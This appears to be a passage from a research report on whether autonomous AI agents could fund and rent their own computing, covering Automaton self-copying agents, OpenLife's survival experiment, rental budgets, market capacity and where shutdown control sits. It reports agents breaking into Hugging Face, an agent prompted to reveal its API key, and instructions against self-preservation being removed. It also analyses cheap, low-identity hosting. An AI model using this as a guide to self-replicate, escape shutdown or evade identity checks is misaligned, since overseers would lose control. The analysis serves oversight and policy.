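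Traders known as "snipers" also exploited the agents directly by watching the wallets that paid for new launches and buying up each new token within the same block, before ordinary buyers could. The developers rewrote the launch procedure twice to stop them. The developers could also shut down any agent with a kill switch, and X could suspend the accounts the agents relied on for attention. Phala nevertheless advertises that the agents evolve "without human intervention".

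Spore.fun shows that software in a protected environment can hold money and spend it on computing for months. But Phala's team both created the experiment and rented out the machines, so the experiment isn't evidence that an unrelated seller would accept an agent as a customer.

Hu and Rong also describe an earlier agent, Terminal of Truths, which the researcher Andy Ayrey created as performance art. It received $50,000 in bitcoin from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, and its token's valuation peaked at $1 billion in December 2024. The gift could keep a small agent running for years, but Terminal of Truths was already famous when it received the money, and an agent that asked after many others had would probably get nothing.

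### Conway's Automaton

A developer who calls himself Sigil announced the Automaton, an open-source program, on 17 February 2026. He called it the first AI that "earns its existence". Conway Research's *Automaton*, the project's description of the code, explains how it works.

A person starts the program, names the agent, writes its first instructions and supplies a wallet address as its creator. The program then generates a wallet for the agent and uses it to get an account key from Conway, without an e-mail address or a card. The agent buys server time and model outputs from Conway with stablecoins, through x402. It switches to a cheaper model and runs less often as its credit runs down, and it stops when the credit reaches zero. An agent with spare money can rent another server, fund a new wallet and start a copy there with instructions of its own.

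If this works as described, an Automaton can become a customer by itself, whereas io.net's Agent Cloud needs somebody to log in and create the key. Christopher (2026) points out in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* that Conway's contribution was to combine existing parts around the rule that an agent must earn money or stop running, and that Conway had yet to prove it could supply computing on any meaningful scale.

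The arrangement shifts the agent's dependence to Conway. The agents run on Conway Cloud, for which Sigil says he bought the physical servers. The four models it offered by name in February were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, which are closed, and Kimi K2.5, which is open-weight. Conway presumably has its own accounts with the companies behind the closed models, and any of those companies could close its account. Somebody could adapt the code to use other suppliers, but as published, every Automaton is an API-dependent agent with Conway as its only supplier.

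After an agent starts, its creator can still add money to it with a command in Conway's software, and has full rights to inspect any change the agent makes to itself. An agent that survives for months may therefore be funded by its creator rather than by customers, and the only way to tell is to check its payment history.

The number of Automatons that ever ran is hard to determine. *Automaton*, a repost by AI Explorer, reports more than 18,000 registered agents within days of the launch. Automatons register on Base through ERC-8004, the agent registry in which few identities list a service, so the number of registrations is weak evidence of how many agents were running and doesn't show how many earned money.

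Tiphis's *Surviving as an AI Agent* describes running on Conway Cloud, supposedly in the words of an agent called Fortune Cat. According to this account, the agent had run for more than 230 hours, or about ten days, and had $7.61 of credit left. It used MiniMax's M2.5 model by default. MiniMax charges about a dollar an hour for continuous use, so the credit would last less than eight hours, though it could last longer if the agent slept between tasks.

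The article lists "revenue models that actually work", including technical writing and paid research, but doesn't say that any of them had earned money. It ends with a request for tips. Fortune Cat had also started 371 other agents in ten days to do parts of its work, and none of them were still running. These were short-lived workers rather than independent copies, but they show why a large number of copies is poor evidence of persistence, because the whole group still depended on a single balance of $7.61.

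Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objected to the whole project within days. According to Christopher, he argued that agents without meaningful oversight lengthen the feedback loop between people and AI, and that Ethereum should provide guardrails instead. Nader Dabit, a software developer, answered that progress in cryptocurrency has usually come from people who built strange things before anyone understood their use. Christopher would like more such experiments, but in controlled settings. That seems sensible, since the main open question about the Automaton is whether it can earn money, and researchers can test this with agents they can stop.

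### Ledgers from other small agents

Other agents' records are similarly discouraging. Build or Die, a platform whose agents try to sell services before their budgets run out, publishes short accounts of those that fail. One agent went through 950 cycles of activity without a caller. Another received five calls, all free. A third spent $2.61 on a website that was supposed to pay people for watching advertisements. Because these accounts cover only failed agents, they can't provide a survival rate, but they do suggest that a lack of customers was a common reason for failure.

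Some agents have an operator who pays the larger bills. *Agent Economics*, by kai-familiar, records about 19,950 satoshis in tips, or roughly $20 with bitcoin at $100,000, and nine satoshis in small automatic payments. The agent's paid services had no users. The operator paid for the model, and most of that cost came from reading the agent's own records and checking for news, not producing anything to sell. An agent can therefore run up a large inference bill while it waits for work, which matters for the break-even condition in Qu and colleagues.

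### Six agents with $600 each

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful test so far. Six agents started in the spring of 2026 with a balance of $600 each and no assigned job. Two ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, two on Gemini 3.1 Pro, one on GPT-5.4, and one on Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model, on a local machine. Every model call reduced an agent's balance, and an agent with nothing left would count as dead.

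None of the six agents earned enough to keep going before its money ran out. From 9 May the researchers paid each agent an allowance of $15 a day. On day 79 an agent called sami published a short book of its own essays, and on day 85 a stranger bought it for $5, a third of one agent's daily allowance. Masumori and colleagues call this the first income any agent earned outside a task the team had assigned.

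At first the software woke sami every five minutes. Each wake-up cost a few cents, and dozens of them a night used up most of sami's daily budget, so the researchers lengthened the interval. They also opened accounts for the agents, repaired failures and added tools that the agents asked for. The agents needed this regular human help even to reach this level of performance.

In late April the team removed instructions that told the agents not to seek self-preservation or resources, and told them instead that they were artificial life. The agents then did much more without being prompted but still didn't earn enough to pay their bills, so lack of initiative doesn't explain their low earnings. Masumori and colleagues attribute them to the agents' limited ability to sustain work they chose themselves, and to an internet built for people, with phone verification and tests meant to keep software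 out. They also observe that models good at solving assigned problems are much worse at finding problems whose solution would help them survive.

Cheaper hardware would not have let the agent cover its costs. A self-hosting agent could run Gemma 4 26B for less than the $15 allowance, because the model's 4-bit weights take about 13 GB and fit on an RTX 4090, which rents for about $9 a day on Akash. But the agent earned $5 in 12 weeks, which would not have paid for one day.

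Sami's own accounts differ from the paper's. The samiopenlife blog post *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned* reports one payment that the paper doesn't count, $50 for building a bot. The client may have been connected with the research team, which would explain the omission. The post's spending figure is 79 days at $30 a day, whereas $600 plus a month at $15 a day comes to only about $1,050. Even if the agent did earn the $50, that is 63 cents a day, less than the 82 cents a day that a small server costs at MaxiDed's median price of $25 a month, before any spending on a model.

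The same post explains how the agent lost its sales channels. Two publishing platforms closed its accounts without giving a reason, a third limited how often it could post, one job marketplace rejected all its bids, and another never brought it any work. This weakens the example of the agent that reportedly earned about $200 in a week from mass-produced blog posts, because a platform can ban such an agent after a good week and leave it with rent to pay and no income.

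By August, an account that differed from the paper had appeared. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* reports that the researchers walked away, that five agents died and that sami supported itself by freelancing. The article relies on a single thread on X and warns readers to treat the details carefully. The paper, which covers the period to mid-June, describes constant human involvement and an allowance for all six agents. Sami's income could have grown over the summer, but the article gives no earnings figures.

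### What agents can earn from ordinary work

OpenLife's agents had to find their own customers. *Remote Labor Index* (2025) instead tests agents on 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, giving them the same instructions and files that a paid professional received. Human evaluators compare each result with the professional's work, and the "automation rate" is the share of projects in which the agent's version is at least as good.

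The best agent scored 2.5% when the test appeared in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Fable 5, a closed model from Anthropic. The newer models also had better supporting software, so only part of the improvement comes from the models themselves.

These rates indicate how much an agent could afford to spend on each attempt. Suppose a client pays *V* dollars for acceptable work and nothing otherwise. An agent that succeeds with probability *p* breaks even when the cost of an attempt, *C*, satisfies

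$$C \leq p\,V$$

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives the median project a value of $200. The last column below uses that price.

| Agent's model | Automation rate | Most it could spend per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Best at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% | $5.00 |
| Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | $8.34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $12.60 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $16.60 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $31.60 |

An API-dependent agent could plausibly attempt some projects for less than $31.60 each. A self-hosting agent that rented eight H100s and matched Fable 5's success rate would need to complete about 17 attempts a day to cover its daily rent of $524. That success rate is a generous assumption, because the table includes no open-weight models.

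With real clients, the agent would earn less than this calculation suggests, because a freelancer whose work fails five times out of six soon has terrible reviews and no customers. The agent could improve its odds by taking only jobs that suit it, but those may pay less than $200, and other agents would compete for them. It would also need to recognise its own failures before sending them to a client. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that AI judges score the work too generously, so an agent that checked its own work would probably let a lot of bad work through.

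The Decoder gives a slightly higher rate for Fable 5, 16.1%, because evaluators had scored only 218 of the 240 projects at the time. If the agent had failed the remaining 22, the rate would have been 14.6%. This uncertainty is small compared with the rise from 2.5%.

More recent models have probably improved further, although the best available evidence comes from a different test. Gemini 4 Carbon leads Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which covers 122 professional tasks, with a pass rate of 45.9%. That rate isn't comparable with scores on the Remote Labor Index, and passing a set task doesn't show that anyone would pay for the result.

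The exam is also useful for comparing costs. Opus 5.5 passed 43.4% of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra 42.6%, but Opus 5.5 produced 21.5 million tokens of output and Astra only 5.1 million. If both charged the same price per token, an agent would pay about four times as much for output from Opus 5.5. That difference is large enough to decide whether an agent breaks even, and forecasters who follow only the success rates would miss it.

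### Copying without customers

Splitting scarce money among copies of a program only makes the money run out sooner. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) tested this with a program that shares openly licensed videos and makes decisions by fixed rules, without an AI model. Every 12 hours, each server decides whether to renew its lease, pay for a copy of itself, or send its remaining money to another server before its own lease expires. The test ran the real program on simulated versions of the Bitcoin network and a server marketplace.

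With a lump sum of €10,000, the network grew to 33 servers and ran out of money by day 153. When the researchers added simulated income, it kept between 40 and 80 servers running over 510 days, with 268 births and 190 deaths. The copying worked only because the simulation supplied the income that OpenLife's agents couldn't find.

The simulated servers also differed in how much money they kept after paying for a copy, from 81 days of rent for the least cautious to 114 for the most cautious. The cautious servers survived no better when income stopped, contrary to what Dogariu and Pouwelse expected, and the less cautious ones multiplied faster. This suggests that selection among self-funding programs could favour fast copying over large reserves, although the result may depend on how long the simulated pauses in income lasted.

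People would still have considerable control over such a network. The servers check for new code every minute and install it automatically, so one change by the developers would reach all of them.

### Rented machines and stolen ones

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had no bills to pay. According to Hyperdimensional, they used only OpenAI's computers and the systems they had entered without permission.

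Their case therefore provides almost no evidence about whether such agents could rent a server. An agent with free access to a company's GPUs has no reason to look for its own, and an evaluation doesn't normally give it money to spend. The incident also provides no evidence about agents elsewhere. An agent that quietly paid for a small server would attract far less attention than one that attacked a company, so even a lack of reported cases would be weak evidence that none had occurred.

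The incident matters more for policies on GPU sellers, because identity checks at a marketplace can't stop an agent that takes over somebody else's machines. An agent using stolen computing would pay no rent, so it could survive on earnings far too small to pay for Akash or Conway, until the owner noticed and shut it out.

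## How these sellers compare with mainstream clouds

An agent with money could also try to rent from the large clouds, which have far more GPUs than any token network. They verify new customers more strictly than most GPU marketplaces do, but usually don't require a passport.

### What a large cloud asks of a GPU customer

According to the account guide from AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, a new customer must supply an e-mail address, a postal address, a phone number and a valid payment method. The customer then enters a code from an e-mail, solves a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep software out) and enters a PIN received by phone. Activation usually takes minutes but can take a day. AWS gives personal accounts the same features as business accounts, so it doesn't formally require a company. It offers no way to open a standalone account through its API, so an agent would have to sign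 up through the website.

The best models might well be able to complete the forms, since they usually pass AISI's simplified identity checks. The card and the phone number are harder to obtain because both are usually tied to a person. Phone verification also hindered OpenLife's agents.

A new cloud account may not include access to GPUs. AWS limits how many virtual processors (vCPUs) each account can run in each region, with separate quotas for different kinds of machine. The China-region edition of AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2* lists default quotas of five vCPUs for ordinary servers and zero for the machine families that include Nvidia GPUs. Defaults in other regions may differ.

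Customers who want GPUs therefore have to request a quota for them. Since August 2025 AWS has rented out machines with a single H100, which need a quota of 16 vCPUs. A server with eight B200s needs 192. AWS's *How do I request a vCPU service quota increase* tells customers to apply separately for each region and to name the machines they want in a description of their use. AWS can question a large request and refuse it. An agent might write a convincing description, but AWS would probably look more closely at a request for eight GPUs from a new account.

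Jamison (2026), in *AWS EC2 & SageMaker GPU Instance Quota Increase Assistant*, calls the process of requesting a GPU quota increase "complex and error-prone" for startups. Jamison had a reason to stress the difficulty, having entered a tool for this problem in an AWS competition.

Google also verifies a customer's identity and payment method at sign-up, and in some countries their bank account. New customers get $300 of credit for 90 days, but they can't add GPUs or request a higher quota until they upgrade to a paid account. In *Cloud Run GPU Quota Not Activated After 50+ Hours on Paid Account* (2026), a customer on Google's forum reports that their GPU quota was still zero more than two days after upgrading. This is one complaint about one Google service, but an agent whose lease was about to end could not wait that long.

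### Agents on a person's account

An agent can avoid most of this if a person lets it use their identity, and in 2026 several companies made that much easier. On 30 April, Cloudflare (2026) announced that agents could open Cloudflare accounts, buy domain names and put software online. The person signs in to the payments company Stripe, and the agent picks a service from a catalogue. Stripe vouches for the person's identity, Cloudflare opens an account if the person doesn't have one, and the agent receives the credentials to use it. Stripe also sends Cloudflare a payment token, so the agent can spend money without seeing the card number.

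Cloudflare says that, apart from granting permission and accepting its terms, "no human steps are otherwise required". io.net and Hyperbolic made similar claims for their agent services. As with those services, the customer is still a person, in this case one with a Stripe login. Stripe says the arrangement, called Stripe Projects, creates services "in accounts you own". Its partners include software hosts such as Fly.io and Vercel, and its templates use OpenRouter for model answers, so an API-dependent agent could get nearly everything it needs this way.

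By default, Stripe lets an agent spend at most $100 a month with any one provider. That is several times the monthly cost of a small server, but it covers only 100 hours of running a model at $1 an hour, or about 14 hours of renting an H100 on AWS. To spend more, the agent needs a person to raise the limit.

Cloudflare also invites other platforms to vouch for their own signed-in users, as Stripe does. The identity information Cloudflare receives would be only as reliable as each platform's checks, which might go no further than confirming an e-mail address. If many platforms join, a regulator would need to know how each one checks its users, because Cloudflare would no longer identify customers mainly through its own sign-up page.

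With AWS, a person logs in and then lets an agent manage the account from the command line. According to AWS's China-region documentation, the session stays valid for up to 12 hours without human intervention. An agent whose developer disappeared would therefore lose access within 12 hours unless it held other credentials to the account.

### A month's budget

The budgets below cover a 30-day month, or 720 hours. They combine the hourly prices from autumn 2026 with three kinds of agent: one that buys its model's answers, one that runs a mid-sized model such as Mistral Small 4 on a single H100, and one that runs a trillion-parameter model on eight H100s. For the agents that rent GPUs,

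$$\text{monthly rent} = \text{number of GPUs} \times \text{price per hour} \times 720$$

Running eight H100s for 30 days (720 hours) costs $15,725 on Akash, at $2.73 per GPU-hour, and $39,629 on AWS, at $6.88. MiniMax says its model costs $1 an hour to run continuously, so an agent that uses it through an API would pay $720 over the same period, plus the price of a small server.

The table shows the income each agent needs to break even. The number of jobs is how many $200 projects its clients would have to accept and pay for in a month. The median project in the Remote Labor Index is worth $200.

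| Agent | Mainstream cloud | GPU marketplace | Crypto-paid host |
|---|---|---|---|
| API-dependent | $720 (4 jobs) | $734 (4 jobs) | $745 (4 jobs) |
| One H100 | $4,954 (25 jobs) | $1,966 (10 jobs) | $1,966–3,027 (10–16 jobs) |
| Eight H100s | $39,629 (199 jobs) | $15,725 (79 jobs) | $15,725–24,216 (79–122 jobs) |

The API-dependent agent pays nothing for its server because Google gives each customer free use of one very small machine each month. The marketplace figure uses Akash's cheapest GPU, at two cents an hour, as a stand-in for a small machine. The figure for the crypto-paid host is $25, the median price at MaxiDed for a small server on which abuse wasn't allowed.

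The GPU prices for crypto-paid hosts are assumptions, because good evidence about their GPUs is lacking. They range from Akash's price to 54% above it, which was MaxiDed's markup on dedicated servers that allowed abuse. All the figures are minimums because they leave out tools, transaction fees, failed attempts and the second small server that a self-hosting agent needs to monitor its GPUs.

**The API-dependent agent** would save little by using a cheaper server, since the server is at most 3% of its bill. Google's free machine includes 1 GB of outgoing data a month, and Google charges for anything above that. An agent that sent a 100,000-token record of its work with every request would send about 0.4 MB each time and reach the limit after 2,500 requests, an average of three to four an hour over the month.

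The agent can also cut its spending when it has no customers. If it ran its model for one hour in ten, it would spend $72 on the model and $97 in total, including a crypto-paid host. None of the other agents in the table could run on so little. Still, $97 is much more than the $5 that OpenLife's agent sami earned from a stranger in 85 days.

The agent with one card saves about $3,000 a month by renting on Akash instead of AWS. It could save more by renting an older A100, which can hold the same model and costs $1,202 a month on Akash. With an RTX 4090 and a model like Qwen3-32B, the rent falls to $259, well below the API-dependent agent's $720. Self-hosting can therefore be cheaper for an agent that keeps a small model busy all day. The table assumes that a client would accept the same work from any of these models, though a busier or more capable one might earn more.

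The agent with eight cards would need clients to accept more than two jobs a day if it rented from Akash, and nearly seven if it rented from AWS. The best model in the Remote Labor Index succeeded on about one project in six, and it was closed, so a self-hosting agent couldn't download it. No published record shows a self-funded agent earning anywhere near this much from customers.

### Identity, uptime and who can switch the agent off

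| | Mainstream cloud | GPU marketplace | Crypto-paid host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity demanded | Card, phone and address, with approval for GPUs | Usually an account with a confirmed e-mail address or outside login, but only a funded wallet when using Akash directly | From an e-mail address to a full identity check |
| Expected uptime | About 99.5%, the estimate for a GPU server in a data centre | No market-wide figure; 99% would satisfy Akash's proposed standard for better providers | No general figure; about a 5.5% chance of losing the server each month at MaxiDed's rate |
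| Who can switch the agent off | The cloud company or the account holder | The machine's owner and, except on Akash, the company running the marketplace | The host, or the larger company from which it rents |

If an agent uses a model through an API, the bottom row of every column also includes the model service. The issuer of an agent's card or stablecoin could also stop the agent's payments.

The size of the model affects uptime as much as the choice of seller does. If each of these machines fails once every 67 hours and the agent finds a replacement immediately, the one-card agent is up 99.8% of the time and the eight-card agent 98.3%, because the eight-card agent has a far larger model to reload. An API-dependent agent only has to reload its own program and notes.

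Poor uptime doesn't cancel the marketplace's price advantage, so finding a suitable machine is a bigger problem than keeping it running. An agent that is up a share *a* of the time pays its hourly rent divided by *a* for each working hour. Eight H100s cost $22.22 per working hour on Akash at 98.3% uptime, compared with $55.32 on AWS at 99.5%. The Akash machines would have to be down 60% of the time before AWS became cheaper, though customers would leave long before that.

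### How many copies the market could hold

Akash had 249 GPUs online in June 2026, and 130 of them were idle. Even if all the idle GPUs had been H100s in groups of eight, they could have supplied at most 16 agents with a trillion-parameter model each. The real number was much lower because the average provider had only four GPUs.

Rents would rise before every server was taken. During the Pearl boom, 94% of Vast.ai's budget cards were in use, and Basu attributes 23 percentage points of the rise in their rents to mining. To bring Akash from its June level to 94%, agents would have had to rent another 115 GPUs, enough for 115 copies with one card each or 14 copies with eight. If rents then rose by 23%, each of the 14 would owe another $3,600 a month as soon as it needed a new lease. Higher rents would also attract more owners, but probably few with eight spare H100s.

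The sellers would notice even sooner. An agent renting eight GPUs at $524 a day would pay the equivalent of about a tenth of Akash's daily gross revenue in May 2026. Sixteen such agents would pay $251,600 a month, almost exactly what the network earned from leases in the first three months of that year. Their owner could spread the payments across many wallets, but the network has only 61 providers, so that much new demand for its scarcest machines would still be conspicuous.

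Larger markets could host more agents. io.net claims more than 10,000 GPUs in a press release, enough for 1,250 agents using eight GPUs each if every GPU were suitable, which is very unlikely. At Akash's prices, those agents would owe $19.7 million a month in total. The highest estimate of genuine x402 commerce on the Base blockchain was $20.3 million over nine months, so agents that relied on such payments would run out of customers well before they ran out of io.net's GPUs.

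Growth would also take time. Suppose each eight-card agent earns 10% more than its rent, the copies pool their surplus, and each new copy needs a month's rent in advance. The number of copies then grows by 10% a month, going from one to 16 in about 29 months. A 10% rise in rents during that time would wipe out the surplus.

Copies that rely on a model company's API face fewer limits. Each month, a thousand of them would pay about $25,000 for small servers, which hosting companies could easily supply, and $720,000 for model answers. They would also need clients to accept 3,725 jobs. A model company would have good reason to investigate that many linked accounts.

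The quota on a mainstream cloud also limits how quickly an agent can copy itself. Five vCPUs would allow only two servers with two vCPUs each. AWS raises quotas as an account's usage grows, and a customer with an organization account can use the API to open more accounts, each with its own quotas. But those accounts all belong to the same organization, so once one is found, the others are easy to find.

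### Where the control is concentrated

An agent is hard to stop if it can replace every supplier that turns it away, and some suppliers are much easier to replace than others.

| What the agent needs | How concentrated the supply is | Which agent depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| A small server | Very widely spread; MaxiDed alone drew on 394 hosting companies | API-dependent |
| Answers from the best closed models | A few developers, even when a reseller stands in between | API-dependent |
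| Answers from open-weight models | Many services | API-dependent |
| One gaming card | Many owners, most of them reached through a few marketplaces | Self-hosting |
| Eight linked data-centre GPUs | Large clouds, specialized clouds and a few marketplace providers | Self-hosting |
| Stablecoins for x402 | One issuer, Circle, accounts for 99.6% of the money | Either kind |

The agent that is cheapest to run can choose from the most servers, but it may depend heavily on a handful of model developers. It could switch to an open-weight model to avoid this, though it would lose some ability. The self-hosting agent depends instead on the much smaller number of companies and people who own suitable hardware. Both agents have few alternatives to Circle for paying through x402, although some sellers accept other coins directly.

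An authority that wanted to limit self-hosting agents could therefore focus on eight-GPU servers. Supervising every seller of small servers would take far more work and mostly affect ordinary customers.

### Whether these markets matter

Some people think identity rules are a small obstacle because an agent needs only one willing seller. Qu and colleagues hold a version of this view, and add that even rare agents could do a lot of harm, as early malware did while it was still rare. They would rather watch for unusual patterns in how software orders machines and make fully automated ordering more costly. They also suggest attaching legal duties to an agent's assets so that a court could freeze or seize the assets. People who enabled or profited from the agent would remain liable.

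The budget best supports this argument for the API-dependent agent. Its server costs $25 or less and is available almost anywhere, so a rule that covered only GPU sellers would miss it. The argument also holds fairly well for an agent with one gaming card. It is weak for a trillion-parameter model, because a seller that doesn't vet its customers is of little use unless it has eight suitable GPUs. The rules could also raise an agent's costs without stopping it. An agent that had to move from Akash to AWS would pay $23,900 more a month for its eight GPUs, if AWS accepted it.

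Sceptics who call these markets marginal are right about the largest models in 2026. They point to poor hardware, thin supply and traceable payments, and SemiAnalysis's failed attempts to rent on Akash fit their view, as do the 16 servers. But a small model can run on one RTX 4090, which rents for $259 a month and is neither scarce nor especially poor for that purpose. At that price, the rental would blend in with those of students and hobbyists, and traceable payments matter to an agent only if somebody is looking for it. The sceptics could become wrong if networks like Akash gained a few thousand data-centre GPUs or if small models became much better at paid work.

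A third group thinks that stolen accounts, hijacked machines and willing sponsors matter more than any marketplace as sources of compute. METR (2026), an organization that tests what AI models can do, reported that somebody stole one of its API keys in March 2026 and used it for three weeks to get answers from models, consuming about $600,000 worth of credits.

The theft began with a researcher's web app for directing agents. The app was supposed to require a Google login, but a fault silently disabled the login and left the app open to the internet for several days. METR suspects that the attacker was scanning newly registered websites for exposed keys. The attacker then asked an agent running in the app to reveal its key.

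The thief used about $28,600 of credit a day. At Akash's prices, that would rent 54 servers with eight H100s each, far more than Akash has. At MiniMax's price, it would keep nearly 1,200 API-dependent agents running. The thief didn't need a card or a passport to use the key. Nothing in METR's account suggests that an agent stole the key for its own use, but the case shows that a stolen credential can be worth far more than any self-funded agent has yet earned.

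The key was also unusually useful to a thief. It had no spending limit, and METR received no bill because the model's developer had provided the credits for free. METR's staff were also used to heavy usage and odd error messages. METR has since added spending alerts where it can. Stripe's default limit of $100 a month would have cut the thief's take to one six-thousandth of what it was, although an organization that runs large tests would have raised the limit. An agent that relied on stolen keys would have to keep finding new ones, and each theft would give investigators another chance to trace it.

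A sponsor is simpler and more durable. Anyone willing to spend $745 a month can keep an API-dependent agent running, and Stripe Projects now handles most of the setup. OpenLife's agents survived on an allowance of $450 a month each. The sponsor may even expect a profit. Qu and colleagues think agents that share their income with a developer are likely to appear before fully independent ones, because the developer has a reason to build them.

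A sponsor can pass a mainstream cloud's identity checks and let an agent use the account, but the checks leave the sponsor's name on it. That record is useful if the agent causes harm, and it may make the sponsor more careful. A sponsor who wanted to stay unknown would have the same reason as an ownerless agent to use Akash or a crypto-paid host.

The marketplaces remain relevant even though some agents rely on sponsors or theft. Even a sponsor with nothing to hide saves about $3,000 a month by renting an H100 on Akash instead of a mainstream cloud. But among agents with public records, outside funding has mattered far more to survival than sellers' relaxed rules. Sponsored agents can rent from almost any seller. Without that support, agents have so far struggled to earn enough to rent even a small server.
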